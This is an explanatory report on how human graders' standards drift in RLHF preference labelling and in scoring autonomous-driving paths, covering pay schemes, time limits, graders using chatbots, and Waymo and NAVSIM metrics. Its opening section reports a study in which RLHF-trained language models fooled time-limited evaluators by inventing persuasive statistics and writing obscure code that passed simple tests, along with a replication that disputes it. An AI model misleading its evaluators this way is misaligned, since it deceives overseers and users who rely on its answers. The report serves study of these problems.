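The last two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so easier questions cannot explain the rise. After RLHF, the reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests people tended to try.

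A looser standard probably does not explain the rise in wrong approvals. The evaluators did not know which version of the model they were judging, and they earned more for correct decisions. Readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later one, 558 seconds against 540. But the effect on training would be much the same as if the standard had loosened. In the simple threshold model used for exam marking, the rise is equivalent to lowering the grader's threshold by about 0.8 to 1 point.

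The claim that ordinary RLHF produces such persuasive errors is more doubtful. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the original code and found that it cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of questions were unanswerable. The code also gave the reward models no passage at all, so the model being trained could learn to sound right but not to answer correctly.

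Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward model, but restored the text missing from the passages and used a newer language model with step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original study. When they removed the text again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. So the missing text explains most of the lost accuracy, but perhaps not all of the difference between the two studies.

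Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, the task-specific version or the programming experiment. They did find that the code for the programming experiment also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. The replication does not change the finding that people with a few minutes to judge approved many more of the wrong outputs from Wen and colleagues' model after training. But it casts doubt on whether a sensibly built training process would have produced those outputs. Chandna and colleagues still think the underlying risk is plausible.

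*Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives some independent support. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers got the highest satisfaction rating, and misleading language also became more common. On political questions, for instance, vague "weasel words" increased by about 9.8%. These results don't measure whether people mistook wrong answers for right ones, so they don't replicate the human study.

When graders start approving more bad outputs, a company can test whether their standard has loosened or they are missing flaws. It can have them grade outputs from an older model as anchor items. If they now approve more of those too, the standard has probably loosened. The company can also point out the flaw in a new output and ask again. Suppose a driving policy has learned to brake so smoothly that a car crossing the line at two miles an hour seems, on video, to stop. A grader who was fooled will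 reject the clip after seeing the speed record, but one who thinks slow rolls are fine will still accept it. More time and better instruments would help the first grader, while the second needs a clearer rule or a manager who enforces it.

### When disagreement reflects real differences

Li and colleagues object to treating disagreement as an error. They argue that people with different values can reasonably disagree about borderline requests, and that averaging their ratings hides the disagreement from developers. In their data, ratings varied most for requests of moderate to fairly high harm, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm.

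The disagreement followed patterns that random answers would not produce. People with more experience of online abuse rated requests as more harmful, while men, liberals and people with more education rated them as less harmful. Models adapted to individual graders also predicted their ratings better than models that ignored who was rating. But graders' traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the analysis allowed traits to combine, compared with 27% for features of the requests. Traits can only explain differences between people, though, and most of the variation was between requests. Even a reliable link with education could mean either that educated people have different values or that they use the scale differently.

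Repeated questions would help to separate lasting differences from wavering. Suppose each grader has some personal probability p of preferring the first of two answers, and makes a fresh choice each time without remembering the last one. Averaged over graders,

repeat agreement − agreement between graders = 2 × variance of p

If graders agree with one another 58% of the time and with their own earlier choices just as often, the variance is zero. They are all wavering in the same way, and there is no difference in values to preserve. If they still agree with one another 58% of the time but repeat their own choices 90% of the time, the variance is 0.16, about what one would see if 70% of people firmly preferred one answer and 30% the other. A reward model that always followed the majority would then ignore a real minority view.

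Measuring a grader's drift requires repeated items, and most preference datasets have few. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each grader 5–8% of their items again, with at least 20 others in between. At that rate, a company that pays 50 cents for each of 10,000 labels would spend $250–400 on top of its $5,000.

Steady disagreement can still come from different readings of the instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one grader might take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. If the company defines the word and the disagreement shrinks, the graders had probably understood it differently. Differing values become a better explanation if the disagreement persists, especially when the prompt is reworded, and matches how the graders behave or what they think about related issues.

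*Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowdworkers agreed 61.7% of the time when they gave one overall verdict on two answers. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety. Some of the original disagreement was therefore probably about how much weight to give each quality, which the company could decide itself.

Legitimate differences between graders can also cause label drift if the workforce changes. Anthropic's "Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" notes that its pool of crowdworkers changed during the project and that their quality probably improved. Such an improvement makes it harder to tell how much of any shift in the labels came from changes in the chatbot.

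## Evidence on pay, time limits and instructions to graders

Most graders work for money, and the terms of the job can change their labels without changing their opinions. An employer may pay by the item, limit the time, penalise graders who disagree with a colleague or a reference answer, or rewrite the instructions. Not all of these pressures make graders more lenient. Most of the research on them measures whether labels became more accurate, which doesn't show whether graders' standard for a good demonstration changed.

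### Pay by the item

Paying graders per item favours whichever verdict is quicker to give. Suppose a grader earns 50 cents a clip and takes 40 seconds to accept one but 60 to reject one, because the form requires a written explanation for rejections. Accepting then pays $45 an hour and rejecting pays $30, so a grader who is unsure about a clip has an incentive to accept it. If the form required an explanation for acceptances instead, the same pay would favour rejection.

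*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of agreement measures, warns that flat rates reward speed over accuracy and leave careful graders with very low hourly wages. It recommends hourly pay based on how long the work takes.

Bonuses for accuracy seem to help a little. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, paid 307 people £4.50 to label images and offered some of them another £3 for accuracy. They gave people clear rules, incomplete rules or a vague standard. The bonus improved accuracy by about 3%, although it could raise a person's pay by two-thirds. Clear rules improved it by 14% compared with the vague standard. People given both clear rules and the bonus offer were the most accurate, at about 87%, and the slowest, taking 3.4 seconds an image, 32% longer than people with neither.

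These accuracy rates count a wrongly accepted image and a wrongly rejected one as the same mistake, so they can't show whether the bonus made anyone stricter. (In the coloured-dot experiment, where a bonus rewarded consistency, it seemed to slow the shift in people's standards a bit.)

In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), 73% of the Mechanical Turk workers surveyed said a bonus would make them try harder. But one worker said extremely high pay makes people rush to finish as many tasks as they can before others take them. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to designing incentive payments, also cautions that a large bonus may not improve the work.

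### Why paying for agreement can move the standard

A company can't see how carefully a grader watched a clip, and it often has no correct answer to compare with the grader's verdict. It therefore has to base pay on something it can observe, such as agreement with other graders, correct answers on reference items, or consistency when grading the same item twice.

The simplest scheme, called output agreement, pays a grader whenever their verdict matches a colleague's. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, show why this can fail when graders' impressions are more detailed than "good" or "bad". In their example, each grader's impression of an item is its true quality plus a personal error. Quality and error both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

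Suppose a company tells its graders to accept any clip that strikes them as better than −1, a lenient cut-off that 76% of clips pass. A grader's impression of a rolling stop is −1.2, so the honest verdict is "reject". But some of that bad impression is probably the grader's own error, so a grader whose impression is x should expect a colleague's to be about x/2. Here that is −0.6, and the colleague's impression has a 63% chance of being above −1. If the colleague grades honestly, accepting the clip earns the bonus for matching verdicts 63% of the time, compared with 37% for rejecting it.

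This grader would do best by accepting everything down to −2. Once all the graders do that, each does best by accepting everything down to −4, and so on.

| Cut-off the company announces | Clips accepted at first | After everyone adjusts once | After everyone adjusts twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (lenient) | 76% | 92% | 99.8% |
| 0 (the average clip) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 (strict) | 24% | 8% | 0.2% |

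Paying for agreement therefore makes a lenient standard more lenient and a strict one stricter. Even the standard in the middle row is unstable, because a slight error in either direction starts the same drift. Frongillo and colleagues expect a slower drift, in which the graders closest to the cut-off change first, but in both cases the graders end up all agreeing and the labels contain no information.

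This is a mathematical result, and for it to hold in practice, graders would have to know or learn how their colleagues vote. They may not learn much if they never hear which verdicts matched, but they could easily guess that "everybody rolls through that one." According to *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018), output agreement at best reveals the understanding that graders share. It adds that under a related scheme, workers can earn more by copying one another than by telling the truth.

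A better scheme pays graders for agreement but subtracts the agreement that two graders would reach on unrelated clips, so accepting everything earns nothing. Under some conditions this stops the drift, but Frongillo and colleagues find that the company often can't choose where the cut-off settles. In the example it settles at the average clip, so the standard would fall if the clips got worse. The researchers suggest asking graders for "low", "medium" or "high" and letting the company convert those answers into accept or reject, which gives it more control.

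Many of these schemes also assume that graders care only about their average pay. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, point out that real payments often don't rise evenly with the score. They design a scheme that makes honest reporting the best choice for any grader who prefers a higher score. However, its guarantee covers graders who see one of only two possible signals, the simplification that Frongillo and colleagues object to.

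### Repeat checks and reference items

Checking graders against their own earlier answers avoids the need to predict a colleague. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare this with expert checks for people who choose between chatbot answers. They assume that a grader pays attention to a share η of the items and flips a coin on the rest. The chance that a label passes each check is then

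expert check: (1 + cη) / 2

repeat check: (1 + (1 − δ)η) / 2

where c is higher when the grader and the expert have clear preferences that point the same way, and δ is how often even an attentive grader guesses.

If 65% of people would prefer the same answer in every pair, c is 0.09. A fully attentive grader then agrees with the expert 54.5% of the time, and one who attends to 80% of items agrees 53.6% of the time, a difference that is almost impossible to detect. With δ at 0.1, the same two graders pass 95% and 86% of repeat checks. On three of the four real datasets they examined, Liu and colleagues estimate that a company would need experts to check 100 to 500 labels per grader. For a grader who produces 1,000 labels a week, that is 10% to 50% of a week's output, which may be too much checking to be worthwhile.

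They also compare ways of basing pay on the checks. With a single pass mark, a grader can reduce their effort until their score is just safely above it. Under this scheme, the company's loss from being unable to see effort shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks. If pay rises steadily with the score, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the loss to about 44% of its original size under the pass mark and to 25% under steadily rising pay.

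*CRACKS* (2024) paid people to mark geological faults in images, and added $1 for every batch in which a worker's consistency score passed a threshold. A worker could earn at most $91.20, including $20 from these bonuses.

Liu and colleagues model bad grading as random, but a lenient grader can be consistent. Someone who accepts every rolling stop, or who accepts every clip without watching it, earns the full bonus for repeat agreement. A grader who honestly changes their mind loses money, which is a further reason to stick to old verdicts, as one participant in the EvalGen study did without any bonus. Paying for repeat agreement could therefore make that agreement less useful for detecting drift.

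In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of reference items on 90 online graders. Some were ordinary comparisons with a clear answer, and others contained a plain instruction, such as to select the first option. Passing the ordinary comparisons was a better sign that a grader had labelled the remaining items accurately. The experiment didn't vary pay, so it doesn't show whether a bonus for passing would improve graders' work.

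Liu and colleagues recommend choosing the items whose answers are most certain. This works for detecting inattentive graders but works badly for detecting a changed standard. In the threshold model used earlier for exam marking, suppose half the reference clips are full stops and half are fast rolls. A grader whose threshold falls from 1 to −1 gets 93% of them right both before and after the change. Detecting the change requires borderline clips, as with anchor items, but graders who honestly disagree with the answer key would then lose pay.

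### Time limits

A hurried grader should be more likely to miss a breach than to imagine one, so time limits probably let more bad clips through. The experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (2025) gives this some support. People checked labels that appeared to come from a machine, some of which had been made wrong on purpose. Those who took longer made more corrections and missed fewer errors, but they also changed more labels that were already right.

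But people in that study chose their own pace, so the slow ones may have been more conscientious. The simple correlation between time and accuracy was also close to zero. *Counting on Consensus* cites experiments in which strict viewing limits reduced performance, but it doesn't report whether the extra errors were lenient. In the Setswana project, agreement between graders held steady during their biggest increase in speed, so faster work isn't always worse.

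Workers describe much tighter time limits than most experiments impose. In 2025, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them. In the survey, 69% said they had to meet an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short for accurate work. More than 60% said they at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because they lacked time.

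The most detailed accounts are anonymous. One worker at Telus, a contractor for Google, described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that could last three hours, with no pay for extra time. A former worker for the platform Outlier described tasks that expired after an hour, leaving the worker unpaid. Another, at a Google subcontractor, recalled a manager warning, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job".

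Both organisations campaign for these workers and recruited people through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to respond. The report also contains no labels, so it can't show how many bad outputs the raters approved. Still, Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* had relayed similar accounts from Bloomberg earlier, when Google's chatbot was still called Bard.

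In the survey, 31% of respondents had lost access to work through a suspension, and only 14% found the metrics for staying in good standing completely clear. An anonymous rater at GlobalLogic, another Google contractor, described a 97% accuracy target based on documents that didn't cover the range of answers raters saw. The people who labelled data for InstructGPT agreed with one another less than 73% of the time, so on tasks that subjective, raters can reach 97% only by working out what the reviewer would say.

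### Graders who use chatbots

Graders under time pressure can also use a chatbot to do the work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, interviewed three anonymous contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom said people had lost their jobs for this. One of the three admitted doing it and supplied what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of them, confirmed on the record that it removes anyone it catches. These accounts don't establish how common the practice is. One contractor said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, but others may have used chatbots without being caught.

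Graders who use AI are hard to catch. An internal document tells reviewers not to use AI-detection software, which it calls unreliable, and instead to judge the overall pattern, including signs such as repetitive wording and very fast work. Reviewers also must not tell graders what made them suspicious, since that would help graders hide their AI use.

In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), openly provided machine suggestions cut the average time to label a video from 190 seconds to 146. At a fixed price per video, that would raise hourly pay by 30%, giving graders a financial incentive to use such suggestions.

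Bonuses for agreement would give graders more reason to paste in a chatbot's answers. In *HumanAgencyBench*, OpenAI's o3 model matched the crowdworkers' average better than a typical crowdworker did, so a grader paid to match the average might earn more by using its answers. This would also raise agreement between graders. If people normally agree 60% of the time, and half of all labels secretly come from one chatbot that always gives the same answer, agreement rises to 70%. Results on repeat checks would look better too. Whenever the chatbot's developer updated it, the standard behind half the labels could suddenly change.

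Labels can improve when graders use chatbots openly. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models, people working with language models scored 87% and 77% on two measures, compared with 81% and 76% for people working alone. The advantage was greatest on objective tasks, where the models could check facts. But the researchers also found strong biases that varied by model. They could look for these biases because they knew which labels involved a model, which a company doesn't know if its graders use chatbots secretly.

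A fourth contractor told Cox that they sometimes deliberately chose the worst response and sometimes chose at random. This is one anonymous account, but it is a useful test case for the monitoring schemes. Repeat checks would detect the random choices but miss the sabotage, because someone who always picks the worst response is consistent. Reference items with clear answers would detect both.

### When the instructions change

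Vague instructions leave graders to set much of the standard themselves. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that it largely let crowdworkers "use their own intuitions" to define helpfulness and harmfulness. Laux and colleagues compare a ban on driving above 55 miles an hour with a ban on "excessive speed", which requires someone to decide what counts as excessive. They suggest that graders with a vague standard may turn it into a private rule as they go, such as treating every picture of a bleeding person as violent. Nobody writes these rules down, so a company may not notice when one replaces another.

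Unlike an informal change in how graders work, a written change to their instructions is a management decision, and management can record its date. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google changed its instructions for people rating answers from its chatbot, Gemini, in late 2024. Previously, raters who lacked "critical expertise" in a subject were supposed to pass the answer to someone else. The new policy encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. A rater without medical training might then approve a clear, confident answer that contained a wrong dose. Any resulting error would probably be towards leniency about facts, although neither organisation measured this.

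In a response published by Android Authority, Google said that raters also judge style and format and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms". Google said it uses the ratings in aggregate to measure how well its systems work. If so, a looser standard would distort Google's measurements of Gemini's progress more than it would change Gemini's training.

An anonymous fact-checker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about instructions that were revised three or four times in quick succession. Some graders will still be following the second version when the fourth comes out. Managers can also change a standard without editing the written instructions, as they may have done at Tesla if labellers took the low priority given to speeding as guidance.

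Labels from before and after a change in grading standards can end up in the same dataset under the same name, whether or not the change was written down. Suppose 60% of a company's clips come from the strict period in the earlier example, when graders accepted 10% of rolling stops, and 40% come from the lenient period, when they accepted 60%. Overall, graders have accepted 30% of the rolling stops. If the recordings again contain 70 rolling stops for every 30 full stops, about 42% of the accepted clips at empty stop signs show a rolling stop. A policy that samples from those clips would roll at that same rate, which matches neither the old standard nor the new one.

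If the company stored the guideline version with each label, it could drop the older clips or have graders regrade them under the new rule. If the standard drifted without a written change, there would be no version number to sort by, so the company would have to regrade a sample from each month to find out when the verdicts began to differ.

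## How driving datasets score and select human driving

Many researchers who build driving software rely on public recordings of traffic, and they usually call the person at the wheel an expert. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, refer to the "human expert driver" in each recording. "Expert" mainly means that the driver is the example the software should copy, not that somebody checked the drive against the law.

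There are practical reasons for treating ordinary driving this way. Recordings are plentiful, and most end without a crash. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring*, note that almost all software that plans directly from sensor data learns by imitation, because practice in a sufficiently realistic simulator is still expensive. But a recording shows only one way through each situation, and that way might not have been acceptable. Keskar, Trivedi and Greer (2025), in *MTR-VP*, avoid calling the recorded path "ground truth" because other paths might have been just as acceptable.

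### How often recorded drivers break rules

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, published the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of traffic recordings from six US cities. In *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022) call what its drivers did "expert behavior", then measure how far it departs from two rules. One is the advice to stay three seconds behind the car in front. More than half of the drivers kept the full gap throughout, and nearly 80% averaged at least three-quarters of it. These figures overstate compliance, because a driver with nobody ahead counts as keeping the gap.

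The second rule is the speed limit, which more than 60% of drivers kept. That figure excludes vehicles travelling at less than 80% of the limit, most of which were parked or stuck in traffic. The researchers scored each driver by dividing the limit by the driver's speed, and few scored below 0.75. A score of 0.75 means driving 33% over the limit, or 40 miles an hour in a 30 zone, so it doesn't support their conclusion that people seldom exceed the limit by more than 25%.

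Other datasets are harder to compare. *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (2024) gives median values for four of them, which don't show how many people drove too close. The medians do show that recordings can differ within one dataset. In Argoverse 2, the median gap was 30.1 metres in the training portion and 20.6 metres in the validation portion, at almost identical median speeds. Unless one figure is a misprint, the driving of a model trained on the training portion would look overly cautious on the validation portion.

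Apparent violations can also come from bad labels. In the original Waymo motion data, a vehicle appeared to run a red light in 15.7% of scenarios at junctions with signals. When *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (2025) re-estimated the state of the lights, the rate fell to 2.9%. The researchers assumed that red-light running is rare and used the low rate as evidence that their new labels were right, so the 2.9% figure isn't an independent measurement of how people drive. Still, most of the original violations were probably errors in the data.

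Real violation rates also vary between places. *SinD 2.0* (2026), which uses drones to film junctions in Chinese cities, reports that 18.06% of motor vehicles ran the red light at one junction in Chongqing. Among bicycles and other non-motorised vehicles in Tianjin, the figure was 41.71%. A company that treats every recorded driver as an expert would adopt a different standard of driving from each city where it films.

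### Waymo's points system

In Waymo's *WOD-E2E* dataset (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), people grade possible paths instead of simply accepting the recorded one. The dataset contains 4,021 clips of rare situations, such as a person falling off a scooter or a flock of birds on the road. An automatic search found candidates in Waymo's driving logs, and human reviewers kept about 30% of them. The logs mix manual driving with driving by Waymo's own software, so a model that copies them learns partly from an earlier policy.

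For each clip, graders find the moment when the car must make a decision. A model generates up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, and software narrows these to a varied set, usually fewer than 12. Graders choose three paths, at least one of which should show good driving, and score each from 0 to 10.

Every path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency, which includes hesitation. Suppose a grader could score more than three paths, and scored five ways of handling an empty stop sign.

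| Path | Score under the written deductions | Score if the grader overlooks rolling |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth full stop | 10 | 10 |
| Full stop with needless braking | 9 | 9 |
| Full stop with needless braking and hesitation | 8 | 8 |
| Smooth rolling stop | 8 | 10 |
| Full stop with a late reaction and needless braking | 7 | 7 |

A path whose only fault is one legal violation, such as a rolling stop, scores 8. This is the same score as a lawful path that brakes needlessly and hesitates, and higher than a lawful stop with a late reaction and needless braking. If a grader stops counting rolling stops as violations, the rolling stop also scores higher than a full stop whose only fault is braking too hard.

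Waymo regards a path as safe and feasible if it scores at least 6. If the deductions are simply subtracted, a path that broke the law and caused a near miss would qualify. Graders may deduct more when a path has several faults at once, which would probably catch the worst cases, but the paper doesn't specify how much more, so much of the standard depends on the grader. The total also doesn't show why a path lost points, since an 8 could mean a legal violation or two minor faults.

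Xu and colleagues don't report how many people graded each path or how often graders agreed. They check that the metric based on these ratings gives higher scores to models that should be better, such as those with more camera views. This suggests the ratings contain useful information, but it can't show whether graders applied the same standard at the beginning and end of the project.

### How the ratings become a score for software

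Waymo uses these ratings to evaluate driving software through a measure called the Rater Feedback Score. The software proposes its own path, and the measure compares it with the three rated ones three and five seconds ahead. For each rated path, the software earns

rating × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

where d is the distance from the rated path divided by an allowance. There are separate allowances for forward and sideways distance, and d is whichever ratio is larger. Within the allowance, the software gets the full rating. At 20% beyond it, a rating of 10 is worth 6.3. The measure takes the best result from the three rated paths, averages the results at three and five seconds, and raises anything below 4 to 4.

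At high speed, the forward allowance is 4 metres after three seconds and 7.2 metres after five. It shrinks at lower starting speeds, reaching half those distances at walking pace. For a car that starts at 11 miles an hour, the allowance is about 2.8 metres after three seconds and 5 metres after five.

These allowances are too loose to distinguish a brief full stop from a slow roll. A car rolling at two miles an hour gains only 0.9 metres on a car that waits one second at the line. The gap widens as both cars pull away, but it could easily stay within the allowance. Software that rolled could therefore receive the score of 10 that a grader gave the full stop, even if the grader was strict about rolling.

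Because the minimum score is 4, software that exactly follows a path rated 0 gets a 4, the same as software that turns right when all three rated paths turn left.

The ratings were for evaluation. Waymo published the ratings for the 479 validation clips and withheld those for the test clips to judge its 2025 challenge. But at least one entrant, Poutine, also used the score as a reward in training, presumably with the published ratings. A grader's tolerance of a legal fault could therefore directly affect which paths the software learned to propose.

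Poutine scored 7.99, while AutoVLA, whose reward was closeness to the recorded path, scored 7.56. Xu and colleagues credit the choice of reward for Poutine's larger gain from this stage of training. That is plausible, but the two systems also differed in their training data and written reasoning. Without a version of Poutine trained on AutoVLA's reward, it is hard to say how much the ratings contributed.

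Small changes in grading could matter at this level. If graders dropped the legal deduction from the best-matching path in one scene out of ten, software that followed those paths would gain 0.2 points on average. For comparison, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *NTR*, raised their planner's score from 7.71 to 8.00 with a new training method, and to 8.05 by combining two models. A shift in grading wouldn't obviously make a challenge unfair, since all its entrants face the same ratings. It would be a bigger problem for anyone comparing scores from two sets of ratings collected a year apart.

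### When the human broke the rule too

NAVSIM, a widely used public test, scores paths by computer. A planner receives camera images from a recorded scene and proposes a path for the next four seconds. A simulator drives the path, and a program calculates the extended score:

score = product of four rule scores × weighted average of five other scores

The four rules concern collisions, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights. Failing any of them outright makes the whole score zero. The average covers progress, time to collision, lane keeping and two measures of comfort. The formula has no term for stop signs or speed limits, so a rolling stop doesn't lower the score and may increase the progress term.

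Cao and colleagues confirm that the 2025 version drops a penalty if the recorded human incurred it too. For each rule, the planner gets full marks if the human scored zero, and its own score otherwise. A planner that runs a red light normally gets zero for the scene, but it gets 100% if the human also appears to have run the light and everything else about the plan is perfect.

The paper's *Supplementary Material* (2025) describes two cases in which acceptable human driving was scored as a fault. In the first, a truck hid a traffic light, and the dataset wrongly labelled the light red. Other video frames showed that it was green, so the driver had done nothing wrong. In the second, a driver passed close to a stationary car in a narrow turn, which was safe but failed the time-to-collision test. The main paper adds the example of briefly entering the opposite lane to get round an obstacle.

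These are good reasons not to penalise such driving, but the filter can't distinguish a mislabelled light from a real red light that the driver ran. If NAVSIM's labels were as poor as Waymo's original signal data, roughly four in five waived red-light penalties would correct a labelling error, and the rest would excuse a real violation. Planners on NAVSIM's leaderboard differ little in their red-light scores. Even a baseline that continues at its current speed passes the traffic-light check in 99.3% of the original scenes.

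The filter also ignores how serious each breach was. If the human's bumper just touched the red-light zone, the filter excuses a planner that drives straight through it. Under the rule on direction, the filter can even excuse a large breach but not a small one. A car that travels between two and six metres against the traffic within a second gets half marks, and one that travels further gets zero. By the published formula, only a human score of zero triggers the filter, so a planner loses nothing if it and the human both go seven metres the wrong way, but loses half its score if both go four.

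Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may hide important failures because "human driving is not always a gold standard for safety", and they suggest refining it in future work. According to *WA-JEPA* (2026), the test's second stage, which uses computer-generated scenes, doesn't apply the filter.

NAVSIM has also had something close to label drift in its own code. *DriveFuture* (2026) uses an asterisk to mark scores from before an official fix to the human filter. Researchers can correct for the change by rescoring old plans with the current code. Later planning papers, including *CLOVER* (2026) and *DriveVLA-M0* (2026), define the extended score with the same filter, so the filter's tolerance affects their comparisons too.

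Waymo's graders and NAVSIM's filter handle emergencies differently. Xu and colleagues object that NAVSIM's earlier score heavily penalises leaving the road, although a car might reasonably do so to avoid a crash. The newer filter solves this only if the recorded human driver also left the road. If the human braked instead, NAVSIM still penalises a planner that sensibly swerves off the road. A Waymo grader can approve the swerve whatever the recorded driver did, but another grader might reject it.

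### What a crowd prefers, and what a ranked list prefers

Another approach is to ask many people which of two drives is better. In *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021), several people compared pairs of drives through each of 92 traffic scenarios. The researchers used these choices to test a rulebook written by hand against models that learned from the choices.

A rulebook ranks rules by importance. In a simple version, the drive that does better on the most important rule wins, and lower rules count only if the drives tie on the higher ones. If avoiding a collision ranks above staying in lane, a car may cross the line to avoid hitting a child. If stopping at a stop sign ranks above comfort and prompt reactions, even a clumsy full stop beats a smooth roll through the sign. Waymo's points system can rank the roll higher, as it does when the roll scores 8 and a late, jerky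 stop scores 7.

People in the crowd often disagreed. *ScenicRules* (2026), which tests a newer rulebook on the same data, reports that the median person matched the crowd's overall preference about 84% of the time. If everyone matched it independently and at that rate on every pair, two people would agree with each other about 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²). That is similar to the agreement rate among the people who labelled chatbot answers for InstructGPT.

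The newer rulebook's rankings differed from the crowd's on about 20% of comparisons. *ScenicRules* attributes much of this to natural variation in human judgement, and a rulebook that matches the crowd nearly as closely as a typical member does is performing fairly well. But the driving that the crowd prefers isn't necessarily safe or legal, so if most people like smooth rolling stops, the rulebook's rankings should differ from theirs.

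Rulebooks can also loosen to match what a crowd tolerates. *ScenicRules* adjusts the thresholds in its rules, such as how much space a car must leave, and builds a separate ranking of the rules for each scenario. If engineers set the thresholds and rankings to match people's choices, a lenient crowd could push the stop-sign rule down the list, while the document would still look like a strict set of written rules. To prevent this, a company would have to decide before it sees the votes which rules the crowd may not change.

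Under a strict ranking, a tiny breach of a higher rule outweighs any breach of a lower one, so a car might brake violently to avoid crossing a line by a few centimetres. Engineers can add thresholds to prevent this, but each one requires another decision about how large a breach to tolerate. The crowd data also suggested that people may judge a breach differently if another road user caused it.

### Checking rules by computer

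An automatic check can apply the same threshold to every clip. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) lists written labels for dangerous or poor driving, one of which applies whenever a vehicle "fails to come to a full stop where a stop is required". That includes rolling through an empty junction, no matter how many other drivers do it. Other labels require more judgment. Speeding counts only when the vehicle "clearly exceeds" the limit, and whoever applies the label for blocking traffic "without necessity" has to decide what was necessary.

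Planners trained on ordinary driving data may do badly when checked on traffic rules. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) tests whether planners obey traffic signs in a simulator while reaching their destination. Standard planners did both in 2.9–9.0% of cases. After training aimed at following the rules, one planner obeyed the sign in 96.6% of 5,800 trials and did both in 71.9%.

A planner fails a trial if it violates the sign or if it obeys the sign and then gets lost, so the very low figures for standard planners don't mean that they broke the rules more than 90% of the time. The retrained planner got lost after obeying the sign in 1,430 trials and violated a sign in 198. Still, the 96.6% figure shows that a planner can learn to follow signs when trained to do so. The remaining violations came disproportionately from crossings and roundabouts, where the right action depends on what other people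 do.

Automatic checks can misjudge driving when their input data is wrong. A program that relied on Waymo's original traffic-light labels would have rejected many lawful drives. Losing a few good demonstrations might not matter much unless the losses are concentrated in one kind of situation. If trucks often hide green arrows, for instance, the filter might discard most of the lawful turns made beside trucks, leaving the policy few examples to learn from.

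A human reviewer could look at the drives that fail a check and record why any of them should stay. This would keep drives such as a swerve around a child or a turn on a mislabelled light in the dataset. The company could also count the exceptions each month. If exceptions for stop signs at empty intersections rose from 2% to 20%, it would know to review those decisions.

### Learning from several scored paths

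Some recent systems train on many possible paths through each scene, including paths that nobody drove. In their work on trajectory scoring, Li and colleagues point out that careful drivers rarely come close to breaking a rule, so a model can't learn from their recordings where the boundary lies. The researchers shift the human's path sideways towards the edge of the drivable area, or forward towards the vehicle ahead. One forward version stops half a metre short of the other vehicle, and three others overlap it by 0.2 to 1 metre.

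A separate scorer, trained on these near misses and violations, chooses among paths from an existing planner. The added examples improved NAVSIM's extended score by 0.4 points for one planner and 0.3 for another. The gains are small, but the method gives the scorer clear examples on both sides of a rule, much as borderline anchor items do for human graders.

In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) train a planner to copy alternative paths as well as the human driver's. For each of about 103,000 recorded scenes, their system, DriveSTA, creates many variations of the human's path and tests them in a simulator. It keeps up to 32 distinct paths that score at least 95 out of 100 and pass further checks on collisions, comfort and direction. About 96,000 scenes yielded at least one such path, with an average of 27 each.

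In 55% of those scenes, at least one alternative scored higher than the human. The best alternative outscored the human by 4.65 points on average. Teaching the planner these alternatives raised its chosen path's score by 0.64 points with the other training settings held fixed. The researchers ran each configuration only once and reported its best result on the benchmark, so gains this small could partly reflect luck.

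A trajectory can outscore the human's without being better driving. Where the human scored below 95, the lost points almost always came from insufficient progress alone, so the higher-scoring alternatives mostly got further along the route in the same four seconds. The human may sometimes have been too slow, but a driver who stops fully at an empty junction also makes less progress than one who rolls through, and none of the checks that Rao and colleagues list covers stop signs or traffic lights. Training that favors these alternatives could replace a lawful human stop with a rolling one that no human drove and no grader approved.

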